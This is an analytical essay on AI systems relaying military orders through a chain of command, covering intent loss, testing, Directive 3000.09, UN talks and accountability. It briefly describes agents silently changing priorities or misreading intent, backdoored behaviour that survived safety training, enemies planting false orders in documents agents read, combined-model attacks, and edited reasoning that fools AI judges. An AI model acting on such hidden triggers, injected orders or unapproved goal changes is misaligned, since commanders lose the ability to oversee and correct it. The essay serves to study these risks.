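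An agent may also see the problem and not report it. Tomašev and colleagues borrow the term "zone of indifference" from management research for the range of instructions a subordinate carries out without question. They argue that current models comply with almost anything that does not trigger a safety rule, so a slightly wrong order can pass through several agents unchallenged. They want agents to question ambiguous requests. If one in ten of the division's 1,364 orders led to a question, a general who spent two minutes on each of the 136 or so questions would need about four and a half hours. Immediate superiors could answer them easily, so the right to answer questions also has to be spread across the levels.

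A commander who issues new orders also needs a way to stop machines from following the old ones. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) gives each delegation an end time and lets its owner cancel it earlier. Patil requires an agent to check for a cancellation before every high-risk action, but only at intervals for medium-risk ones. An end time still works when the enemy is jamming a machine's radio and a cancellation cannot reach it. But it can also end an order that is still needed. If B Company's order ended at 0500 and jamming blocked the renewal, the road would be open while the tanks were crossing. It would be safer to let the authority to fire expire before the instruction to stay in place.

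Writers disagree about what else a machine should do after losing contact. Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, wants a system to pause before any high-stakes action and abort if authorisation does not arrive in time, though it could still move or collect information. In *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It*, a War on the Rocks essay, Nichols (2026) argues that a subordinate must be able to carry out the commander's intent when it cannot reach him.

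If a force stops whenever it loses contact, an enemy can paralyse it by jamming its communications, but a force that keeps going may attack after a cease-fire it hasn't heard about. Stopping can also cause harm, since a vehicle that halts on a bridge blocks everyone behind it. Commanders would therefore need a separate rule for each kind of action.

### The river crossing through such a network

Suppose people command the division and the brigade, and AI systems command every level below. B Company's system receives this order:

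| Part of the order | Content |
|---|---|
| Original intent | Cut the enemy's supply road. The tanks must be across the river by 0600. |
| Purposes above | The brigade secures a crossing for the division. The battalion holds the road bridge so that the tanks can cross. |
| Task | Block the east road by 0400 so that the enemy cannot reach the bridge. |
| Limits | Stay north of the southern boundary. Do not fire into the village. |
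| Report at once if | The bridge falls, or the company can no longer hold the road. |
| Expiry | Authority to fire ends at 0500 and the task at 0630, unless the battalion renews them. |
| After losing contact | Hold the roadblock. |
| Authority | Command the company's own platoons. Ask before using anyone else's. |

Before the attack, the battalion's system sends back its plan to rush the bridge. The checker compares the plan with the original intent and flags that it omits how much weight the bridge can carry, although the checker cannot determine that the bridge is too weak. The brigade commander has no way to inspect the bridge before the attack, so he accepts the risk and adds the ford to the order as an alternative.

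The bridge then collapses, as before. The times below are invented, but they show which safeguards matter.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 0430 | A Company's system reports that its task has failed. B Company's reports that the roadblock has lost its purpose. |
| 0431 | The battalion's system finds the ford in its order, but the ford is south of the boundary. It asks the brigade for permission to cross and warns D Company to get ready. |
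| 0436 | The brigade commander confirms that no friendly artillery is firing there and moves the boundary. A new order replaces the old one. |
| 0437 | D Company sets off for the ford. B Company receives orders to block the track that leads to it. |
| 0440 | The vehicle watching the road sees enemy trucks turn down that track. Its new order mentions the ford, so it reports them immediately. |

The change reaches the vehicles in seven minutes, including the five the brigade commander spends deciding. It took 72 minutes when each headquarters used a third of the remaining time.

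One vehicle is in a hollow, where jamming blocks the new order. It keeps watching its old stretch of road, and its authority to fire ends at 0500. The time limit protects D Company's vehicles if they pass through an area where the old order led it to expect only the enemy. But the vehicle also cannot fire on an enemy at 0505 unless its order makes an exception for self-defence.

The network still cannot decide whether to fire on the trucks, which might be carrying prisoners or engineers sent to mine the ford. In Oktenli's scheme, the possible outcomes are to act, hand the decision to a person, hold or abort. The scheme requires a person's approval for any strike that risks irreversible harm.

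### What a captured vehicle gives away

The vehicle on the ridge was useful because its order mentioned the ford. But if the enemy had captured the vehicle at 0438, they would have learned from that order where the division meant to cross.

Wide distribution makes such a loss much more likely. Suppose each vehicle has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being captured with its computer intact. If all 1,024 vehicles carry the division's intent, the chance that the enemy obtains at least one copy is 1 − 0.999¹⁰²⁴, or about 64 percent. If only the 85 headquarters from division to company carry it, and each faces the same risk, the chance is about 8 percent.

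Encryption offers limited protection, because a machine that acts on an intent must be able to read it. Commanders could send vehicles a narrower purpose, such as "report anything that moves towards the ford", without mentioning the supply road. They could also wait to send the full intent until the division starts moving, when the enemy will soon see the tanks anyway. Both measures leave a vehicle with less guidance if it loses contact early.

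The model on board is also worth capturing. Nichols, a cyber officer in the U.S. Air Force, warns that a captured closed model would give the enemy a new capability and any tactics it learned in training. He would send small models that anyone can download, including Chinese ones, because the enemy would gain little from them. This would put the least trusted models where communications are most likely to fail. It would also recreate the arrangement that broke the most limits when Xu and colleagues compared strong, weak and mixed teams.

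### One model at every level

Using the same model at every level would avoid mixed teams, but every level could then misread an order in the same way. Nichols points out that a fault in a model affects every copy, whereas one soldier's bad day does not affect a thousand others. He cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic trained hidden behaviour into models and found that it survived safety training. Tomašev and colleagues warn that too little variety among agents makes failures spread.

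This matters most for the checker. In the earlier illustration, catching 70 percent of the errors preserved about 86 percent of the intent over five handovers, compared with 59 percent without a check. If the checker runs the same model as the system it checks and shares half of its misreadings, it catches only 35 percent of the errors, and about 71 percent of the intent survives.

Uniformity also has an advantage, because once engineers find a fault in one copy, they can correct it in all of them, which nobody can do with a thousand officers. A sensible compromise might be to use one well-tested model in the chain and a different one for the checker. However, companies train their models on much of the same text, so models from different companies may still make the same mistakes.

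### Could the middle levels go?

If each handover keeps 90 percent of the intent, sending the general's words straight to every machine would deliver 90 percent of it instead of 59 percent. Software can send 1,024 copies as easily as four, so a wide span of control does not limit distribution as it does for people. Another War on the Rocks article predicts that AI agents will let smaller staffs handle more information. An analysis republished by The Republic of Agora (2025) found that smaller staffs produced more workable options than large traditional ones, and did so faster. Both sources concern the size of a staff, though, not the number of levels.

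The middle levels also divide the work. If 1,024 vehicles all read "get the tanks across by dawn", most might sensibly drive to the bridge and none to the east road. To avoid this, they would have to coordinate among themselves, and they form 523,776 possible pairs. A hierarchy has only 1,364 links between superior and subordinate.

A single central planner could assign all 1,024 tasks, but it would need contact with every vehicle and enough local detail to notice the east road, and the whole division would depend on one machine. Alternatively, agents could compete for tasks by bidding in a market. Tomašev and colleagues favour this approach because a central orchestrator can become a bottleneck, but they warn that a task may pass back and forth between barely suitable agents, and that one failure can set off a series of reassignments. They suggest waiting periods before agents may bid again,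 though in the river crossing the enemy could reach the ford during such a wait.

The middle levels also matter when communications fail. If B Company loses contact with the battalion, its system can still coordinate 16 vehicles on the east road. Without a company level, those 16 machines would each have the general's intent but no agreed way to share the work. A mistake at the top would also spread further without the middle levels. If a brigade passes down a wrong purpose, it reaches 256 crews, and the battalion commanders can compare it with the division's intent. A wrong purpose sent directly to every vehicle would reach all 1,024 at once, with no commander in between to question it.

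Automation also weakens the old argument that levels should be removed because each one takes time. If a machine at each level writes its order in a minute, five levels delay the crews by five minutes. A stronger reform is to send the general's intent separately from tasks, boundaries and timings, which armies now send with it. The intent could go directly to every headquarters that needs it, while the rest still passes through the chain. Some levels could probably merge, since a company's system might direct 16 vehicles without platoon leaders. Whether a group of units needs its own level of command depends on whether it has to keep working together when it loses contact with everyone above it.

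### Should machines receive purposes or detailed tasks?

Nichols makes the most direct case for giving machines purposes. He says that a subordinate, unlike a tool, receives an intent and pursues it without further instructions. He therefore argues that armed forces should put agents in units under human commanders, test them on particular missions and give them only those for which they have qualified. He would start with about six officers, each commanding a unit of agents for a year with a staff of ten people. The staff would include a lawyer to set limits beforehand and a technical officer to certify the models. Each unit would record the orders that agents gave one another and no human wrote.

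His evidence is thin. Since 2023 he has run dozens of agents at home that search for underpriced computer hardware, and he reports that they learned to work within his intent. Nobody else audits them, and he admits that when they fail he loses only his own money. No enemy tries to deceive them, as one would in war.

The Pentagon is nevertheless interested in the same approach. *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (Davidovic, 2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for orchestrators that would let people direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language. Commanders would state the effects they want, the constraints, the timing and the priorities.

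Freestone rejects commanding machines in plain language for anything but low-stakes work. Each expression in a programming language has one meaning, whereas the meaning of English depends on context. Armies have made English safer for orders only through fixed formats, common training and trust. People have a reason to believe their colleagues because anyone who misleads others risks punishment and shame, but agents face neither. Freestone expects models to improve but thinks that English will remain just as ambiguous. A language model also receives orders and information as the same kind of text, so an enemy could hide a false order in a document that the agent reads. Freestone would therefore prohibit agents from issuing orders or even communicating with one another, which would rule out a hierarchy of AI commanders.

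Signed orders address part of this objection, because a program outside the model can block any action that no signed order permits. The rest is harder to judge. Balaclava shows how dangerous ambiguous wording is, but even an unambiguous order to hold a bridge is useless once the bridge has collapsed. Formal languages have so far expressed tasks better than purposes, so using them instead of English would leave out much of the information a machine needs when the plan fails.

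Davidovic's objection would remain even if the machine understood English perfectly. An agent told to "maintain air superiority" over a sector chooses its own subgoals and reorders them when a new aircraft appears on the radar. The commander has approved the wording of the order but not the agent's interpretation of it, which determines what the agent does. Davidovic concludes that such agents have no justifiable place in combining battlefield data or managing a battle where lives are at stake. A human subordinate also interprets orders, but he is accountable for the result. Nichols accepts that accountability does not pass down to agents, and concludes that their commander must bear all of it. It is doubtful that one person can be meaningfully accountable for hundreds of orders he never saw.

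Speed adds to the problem. *The Agentic Database and Military Command*, from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, warns that fast autonomous systems on both sides could react to each other until events escalate beyond human control. It says that using agents as the main drivers of decisions is "fundamentally inappropriate" for military command.

The two sides are closer on lethal force than the titles of their papers suggest. Nichols would begin with intelligence and cyber operations and stop before any use of physical force. They disagree mainly about whether agents should pursue purposes and give one another orders in less dangerous work. To decide, an army would need to know how well agents choose a new method when the original plan fails, but none of the experiments with agents measured this.

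The Marine Corps wrote in 1996 that no commander relies on purely detailed or purely mission methods (quoted in NDU Press, 2017). The same probably applies to machines. The battalion's system has to choose between a bridge and a ford, so it needs to know the purpose of its orders. The vehicle on the ridge can manage with the order "watch the road, and report anything that moves towards the ford", as long as it can reach a superior who knows why the ford matters.

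## How could anyone check that the intent was kept?

Before an army lets AI systems write orders for one another, it needs evidence that the orders will still serve the commander's purpose. Testers normally try a system under known conditions, then argue that it will behave similarly in the field. This argument is harder to make for AI agents than for earlier weapons or software.

### What existing tests assume

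Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, examined 26 documents on testing AI and autonomous systems, mainly from the United States, Britain and NATO. They extracted 240 testing practices and asked what each one takes for granted about the system under test. They found eight assumptions, and concluded that agents weaken all of them. The river crossing illustrates how:

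| Testers assume that | With AI commanders at the river |
|---|---|
| They can sort behaviour into classes and try one example of each. | Moving a repair team and moving the company that guards the bridge are both "reassign a unit", but only the second can lose the battle. |
| They know what information the system will receive. | The battalion's system chooses which drones and reports to consult. |
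| The set of connected systems stays the same. | Another battalion's system joins the network overnight. |
| Repeated trials are independent. | The system remembers the last trial. |
| A result stays valid until somebody changes the system. | A month of memories alters its choices, although the software is the same. |
| The goal stays the same. | The system sets new priorities when the bridge collapses. |
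| Parts behave the same way together as alone. | A Company's system receives orders from another machine, in wording no tester has seen. |
| A person can understand the system and intervene in time. | Several levels issue new orders within two minutes. |

The seventh assumption matters most for a chain of command, because an army would like to test each system once and then combine them. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment in which an attacker obtained harmful output 43 percent of the time by using two models together, but less than 3 percent of the time with either model alone. The experiment involved a deliberate attack rather than a chain of orders, but it shows that combining safe systems can produce an unsafe one.

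Richard and colleagues conclude that nobody can currently support a broad claim such as "this system keeps the commander's intent". They propose ten narrower claims that better methods might support:

- **About the task.** The army trusts the agent only for a defined role and context. Testers can recognise a bad plan even when its result looks acceptable. A program checks the most consequential actions against explicit rules before they happen.
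- **About change over time.** Testers can tell a real change in behaviour from ordinary variation between runs. They can trace the change to its cause and judge whether it was justified. Corrections reach everything that relied on the old information, and reach it in time.
- **About agents working together.** Testers re-establish for the whole group the confidence they had in its members. They can observe the messages between agents, trace a failure to its origin, and detect abilities or goals that appear only in the group.

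Their conclusions come from documents and interviews with about a dozen experts. They ran no experiments, and most of the literature they used predates the military use of agents. Secret programmes may already have solved some of these problems, and Chinese or Russian practice could differ.

### Initiative or misreading?

One of Richard and colleagues' scenarios closely resembles the chain in the river crossing. Agents at the strategic, operational and tactical levels exchange summaries in ordinary language, and the system changes priorities without being asked. An observer who sees only the new orders cannot tell whether the system changed priorities because new intelligence arrived or because it misread the commander's intent.

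Imagine that the bridge is still standing at 0440 when the battalion's system moves B Company from the east road to the track leading to the ford. A drone may have detected enemy engineers on the track, or the system may have misread "secure a crossing" as "secure every crossing". Either way, the order is "block the track". B Company's system then writes orders for its four platoons, and they write orders for their 16 vehicles. The battalion commander now has 21 consistent orders. If he compares any of the lower 20 with the order above it, he will find nothing wrong, even if the battalion's system misread the phrase.

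Records of the system's work can show that it had the drone report when it changed its decision, but not that the report caused the change. The agent's own explanation is also weak evidence. Some testers use a second language model to judge agents' records, and Richard and colleagues cite research in which editing an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90 percent.

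Testers can learn more by changing one thing at a time. They could give the battalion's system the same task, to hold the bridge, with two different purposes, and then let the bridge stand in some runs and collapse in others. The right responses would be:

| | "So that the tanks can cross by dawn" | "So that the enemy cannot use it" |
|---|---|---|
| The bridge stands | Hold it. | Hold it. |
| The bridge collapses | Look for another crossing, and ask about the ford. | Report that the enemy can no longer use it, and ask for a new task. |

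A system that heads for the ford after every collapse is reacting to the event without regard to the purpose. If it heads there while the bridge stands, it has probably misunderstood its order. Agents vary from run to run, so testers would have to repeat each combination many times. Richard and colleagues cite a finding that the reported effects of seven of ten recent designs for coordinating agents were smaller than the variation between runs.

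### Adapting Shattuck's experiment

Shattuck gave battalions an order, upset the plan, and compared the company commanders' decisions with their superior's. The same method could work for a chain of machines, with two changes. It would cover several handovers instead of one, and the commander would accept any decision that served his purpose within his limits, instead of looking for the one he would have made himself. For a brigade commander and the AI systems below him, the test could go like this:

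1. The brigade commander writes an order with his intent and limits. He also writes down, for the testers only, which outcomes he would never accept.
2. The battalion, company, platoon and vehicle systems write their orders and plans.
3. Testers disrupt the plan. In some runs the task becomes impossible, in others it succeeds early, and in others nothing happens. They sometimes put the disruption where only one vehicle can see it.
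4. They save every order, report and decision, along with the information each system had at the time.
5. The brigade commander reads the decisions from each level in random order and answers one question about each: does this serve my purpose within my limits?
6. A second officer who knows the intent judges a sample independently, to show how much depends on one man's opinion.

Some of the decisions should come from human officers who faced the same disruption, and the commander should not know which. Without that comparison, an army might reject machines for errors its own officers make just as often, or accept them because their orders are well written. No one has publicly reported such a test of a chain of AI commanders.

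The third step could also include deliberate errors. Testers might change "so that the division's tanks can cross by dawn" to "so that the enemy cannot use it" in the battalion's order and see whether any lower system flags the error. Engineers call this fault injection, and Richard and colleagues recommend it at the points where one agent delegates to another. They warn that a check at each handover catches malformed messages but misses well-formed messages that are wrong.

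### How many trials would be enough?

The number of trials needed depends on how much fidelity the army wants to establish. One trial is a run of the whole chain, and it succeeds only if the brigade commander accepts the decisions at every level. A run with 64 vehicles counts as one trial, because one mistake by the battalion's system can affect all of them.

If the chain is faithful in a fraction *p* of runs, the chance that it gets through *n* independent trials without a failure is *pⁿ*. A chain that is faithful only 95 percent of the time would pass 59 trials in a row with a probability of 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8 percent. After 59 successes, testers can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that fidelity is at least 95 percent. For 99 percent fidelity they need 299, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is also just under 5 percent. A single failure raises both numbers by more than half:

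| Fidelity to establish, at 95 percent confidence | Trials with no failure | Trials with one failure |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 46 |
| 95% | 59 | 93 |
| 99% | 299 | 473 |

A computer can easily run 299 simulations, but judging them takes longer. If the commander reads one decision from each of the four levels in every simulation and spends two minutes on each decision, he needs about 40 hours. A language model could pick out doubtful cases for him. Richard and colleagues think such judges are better suited to this kind of sorting than to certification, because rewording a judge's instructions can change its verdict even when the meaning stays the same.

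The calculation also requires independent trials, and trials aren't independent if the agents remember earlier ones. Suppose the bridge collapses in the first trial, the battalion's system proposes the ford, and the commander approves. If the system remembers this, it may propose the ford in the next 58 trials without considering the purpose. The testers would then have 59 successes, but only the first trial would have tested the system's judgement.

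For example, suppose ten copies of the system each run 30 missions and keep their memories between missions. If the results within each copy are correlated at 0.2, the 300 trials contain roughly as much information as 300 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.2), or 44, independent trials. Even if all 300 succeeded, the evidence would be too weak to establish 95 percent fidelity.

Erasing the memory before each trial removes this connection, but the army would then be testing a system unlike the one it will use, which will have weeks of memories, some of them wrong. A better method is to save the memory of a system in service, start every trial from a fresh copy of it, and repeat the test with memories from other units and other weeks. Each result then applies to systems with similar memories. Richard and colleagues also describe keeping a frozen copy of the system that passed and giving it some of the same live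 missions as the one in the field. If their decisions begin to differ, the old test results may no longer apply.

The choice of situations matters as much as memory. If all 299 trials involve a collapsed bridge, they provide little evidence about a cease-fire or a flood. Makers of self-driving cars face the same problem, and they define the roads, speeds and weather they test for. Richard and colleagues point out that a battlefield is harder to define, because the enemy will look for whatever the testers left out.

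### Directive 3000.09

Even a chain that passed 299 trials could be wrong in one operation out of a hundred, so an army must also choose which decisions to leave to people. The main American rule is Directive 3000.09, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designers to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but does not require a person to approve every target. Breaking Defense quoted a Pentagon official in 2023 as saying the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system".

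The directive relies mainly on review. Three senior officials must approve a new autonomous weapon before formal development begins, and three must approve it again before troops receive it. Some weapons are exempt, including those that defend bases and vehicles against incoming missiles under an operator's supervision. A weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions or surroundings differ substantially from those approved. This rule is hard to apply to an agent whose memory changes its behaviour, because the behaviour can change without anyone modifying the agent.

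One clause comes close to a rule about intent. It requires the weapon to complete its attacks within a time, an area and other constraints "consistent with commander and operator intentions", and otherwise to stop or ask the operator. These are mostly limits, so a vehicle that spent the night defending a bridge in the right place and at the right time would comply even if the bridge was useless.

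The directive also excludes cyber capabilities, unarmed vehicles and systems that are not weapons. It would cover an armed vehicle that chooses its own targets on the east road, but probably not the software that decided to send it there. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating a software-run kill chain as a weapon system itself. This would require a new definition and bring many of the chain's orders under the directive.

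On 5 June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered a revision of the 2023 version within 90 days, by 3 September. The White House also wants a yearly review and AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities". No revised text appears to be public, so the 2023 version is the latest outsiders can read. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions over replacing them. A week after the order, the American senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary that a rapid revision could put soldiers at risk. He asked what would protect them if the revision shortened testing or reduced commanders' ability to use their judgement.

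The American targeting doctrine of April 2026 describes a possible future with "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, which carries a Bloomberg report. At present a person initiates such actions. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions. That is compatible with the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice.

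### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. They still have not agreed on a definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026). Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that international humanitarian law already applies to these weapons. That law requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm. Governments disagree over whether to add rules specifically for autonomous weapons, and whether to make them binding.

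The treaty's members held a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. A group of government experts had agreed on elements of a possible instrument, but not on its legal status. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules fairly soon and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan. Decisions require consensus, so a proposal by Brazil and six other countries to start treaty negotiations failed.

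The conference instead gave the experts two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a significant achievement and said that a binding treaty was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity. It wants states to prohibit weapons that have unpredictable effects or target people directly, and to restrict the rest.

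The experts have also replaced "meaningful human control", the phrase the debate centred on for years, with "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The new phrase lets the amount of control vary with the situation. A system that shoots down missiles over an empty sea could need less control than one that fires near a village. The new phrase also gives governments more room to disagree about what a particular situation requires.

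Neither phrase is much help with derived orders, because the talks concern weapons that select and attack targets. Four levels of software could decide where a company goes and what it must stop, leaving a soldier with control over only the final decision to fire and none over the reasoning that put him there.

### Control or command?

*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that control is the wrong standard for such systems because it assumes machines with little autonomy and people who manage every detail. The paper proposes that people command machines roughly as they command subordinates under mission command, by setting the intent, the acceptable risk and the constraints, and leaving the method open. It does not claim that machines can already fill the subordinate's place. When it compares machines with the principles of mission command, its answer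 for several is "Yes and No", depending on the context.

Approving every order would be slow. If AI systems command everything below the brigade, each battalion produces 84 orders: 4 for companies, 16 for platoons and 64 for vehicles. An officer who spent 30 seconds on each would need 42 minutes, nearly half the time between the bridge's collapse and dawn. He would be tempted to approve them unread, and if one order in a hundred were wrong, he would still be right 99 percent of the time.

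Richard and colleagues describe how approval can become a formality. The system, not the size of the staff, determines how many recommendations an officer receives, so he has the least time for each when the fighting is most intense. Approval rates rise both when the system improves and when officers stop paying attention, so no one can tell from a high rate alone which has happened. Richard and colleagues want armies to record how often officers reject a recommendation, and why. Testers could also put a few faulty orders into an exercise and count how many the officers catch.

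Meaningful human command avoids the 84 orders, but it is open to Davidovic's objection that a commander approves the wording of an order without knowing how the machines will interpret it. His command is meaningful only if he has good evidence of how they will interpret it, which the adapted version of Shattuck's experiment would provide. Until that evidence exists, the proposal depends on trust that nobody has justified.

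People could instead make only the most important decisions. A machine might be free to change the method as long as the purpose and limits stay the same, but need a person's approval to change the purpose, relax a limit or cause irreversible harm. In the crossing with AI commanders, the brigade commander had only to decide whether to move the southern boundary. He had the information he needed and enough time to refuse, and he decided in five minutes. This arrangement fails if a system changes the purpose without detecting the change, because it will not request approval.

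### Who answers for a derived order?

In a human chain of command, each officer answers for the order he wrote. If software replaces four of those officers, four orders have no author whom anyone can question or punish. The American memorandum of June 2026 makes commanders accountable "at every level of command" for protecting citizens' civil liberties, but a level made up of software has no commander of its own.

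Suppose the brigade commander orders B Company to block the track to the ford against enemy combat vehicles. When the order reaches one of the company's vehicles, it has become "fire on any truck", and the vehicle destroys a truck full of prisoners. The brigade commander never wrote those words and may never have seen them. Directive 3000.09 requires people who authorise, direct or operate autonomous weapons to use appropriate care and obey the law of war, but it does not explain how to divide blame when software has rewritten the order several times.

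A complete record would at least show where "combat vehicles" became "any truck". A fair division of responsibility might then look like this:

| What the record shows | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| The brigade's order already allowed fire on any truck. | The brigade commander |
| A lower system dropped the limit, and tests had shown that it often did. | Whoever approved the system for use |
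| A lower system dropped the limit, and an officer approved the result with enough time to read it. | That officer |
| The officer had 84 orders and no time to read them. | Whoever designed the procedure |
| The supplier knew of the fault and concealed it. | The supplier |

American policy puts most of this responsibility inside the armed forces. Trump's national security AI memorandum places accountability for AI in the military chain of command, not with outside regulators, according to Nguyen and Horowitz's *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations. The Pentagon also wants suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Early in 2026, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic, which had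 refused to remove safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. If suppliers may not set such limits, commanders have to state them in their orders and check that they reach every vehicle.

Richard and colleagues suggest giving each uncertainty that remains after testing an expiry date and a named owner. For the battalion's system, one officer could be responsible for repeating the test every month, or sooner if the system joins a new network. If the test is overdue on the night of the crossing, the brigade commander would know that the approval has lapsed and whom to ask about it.
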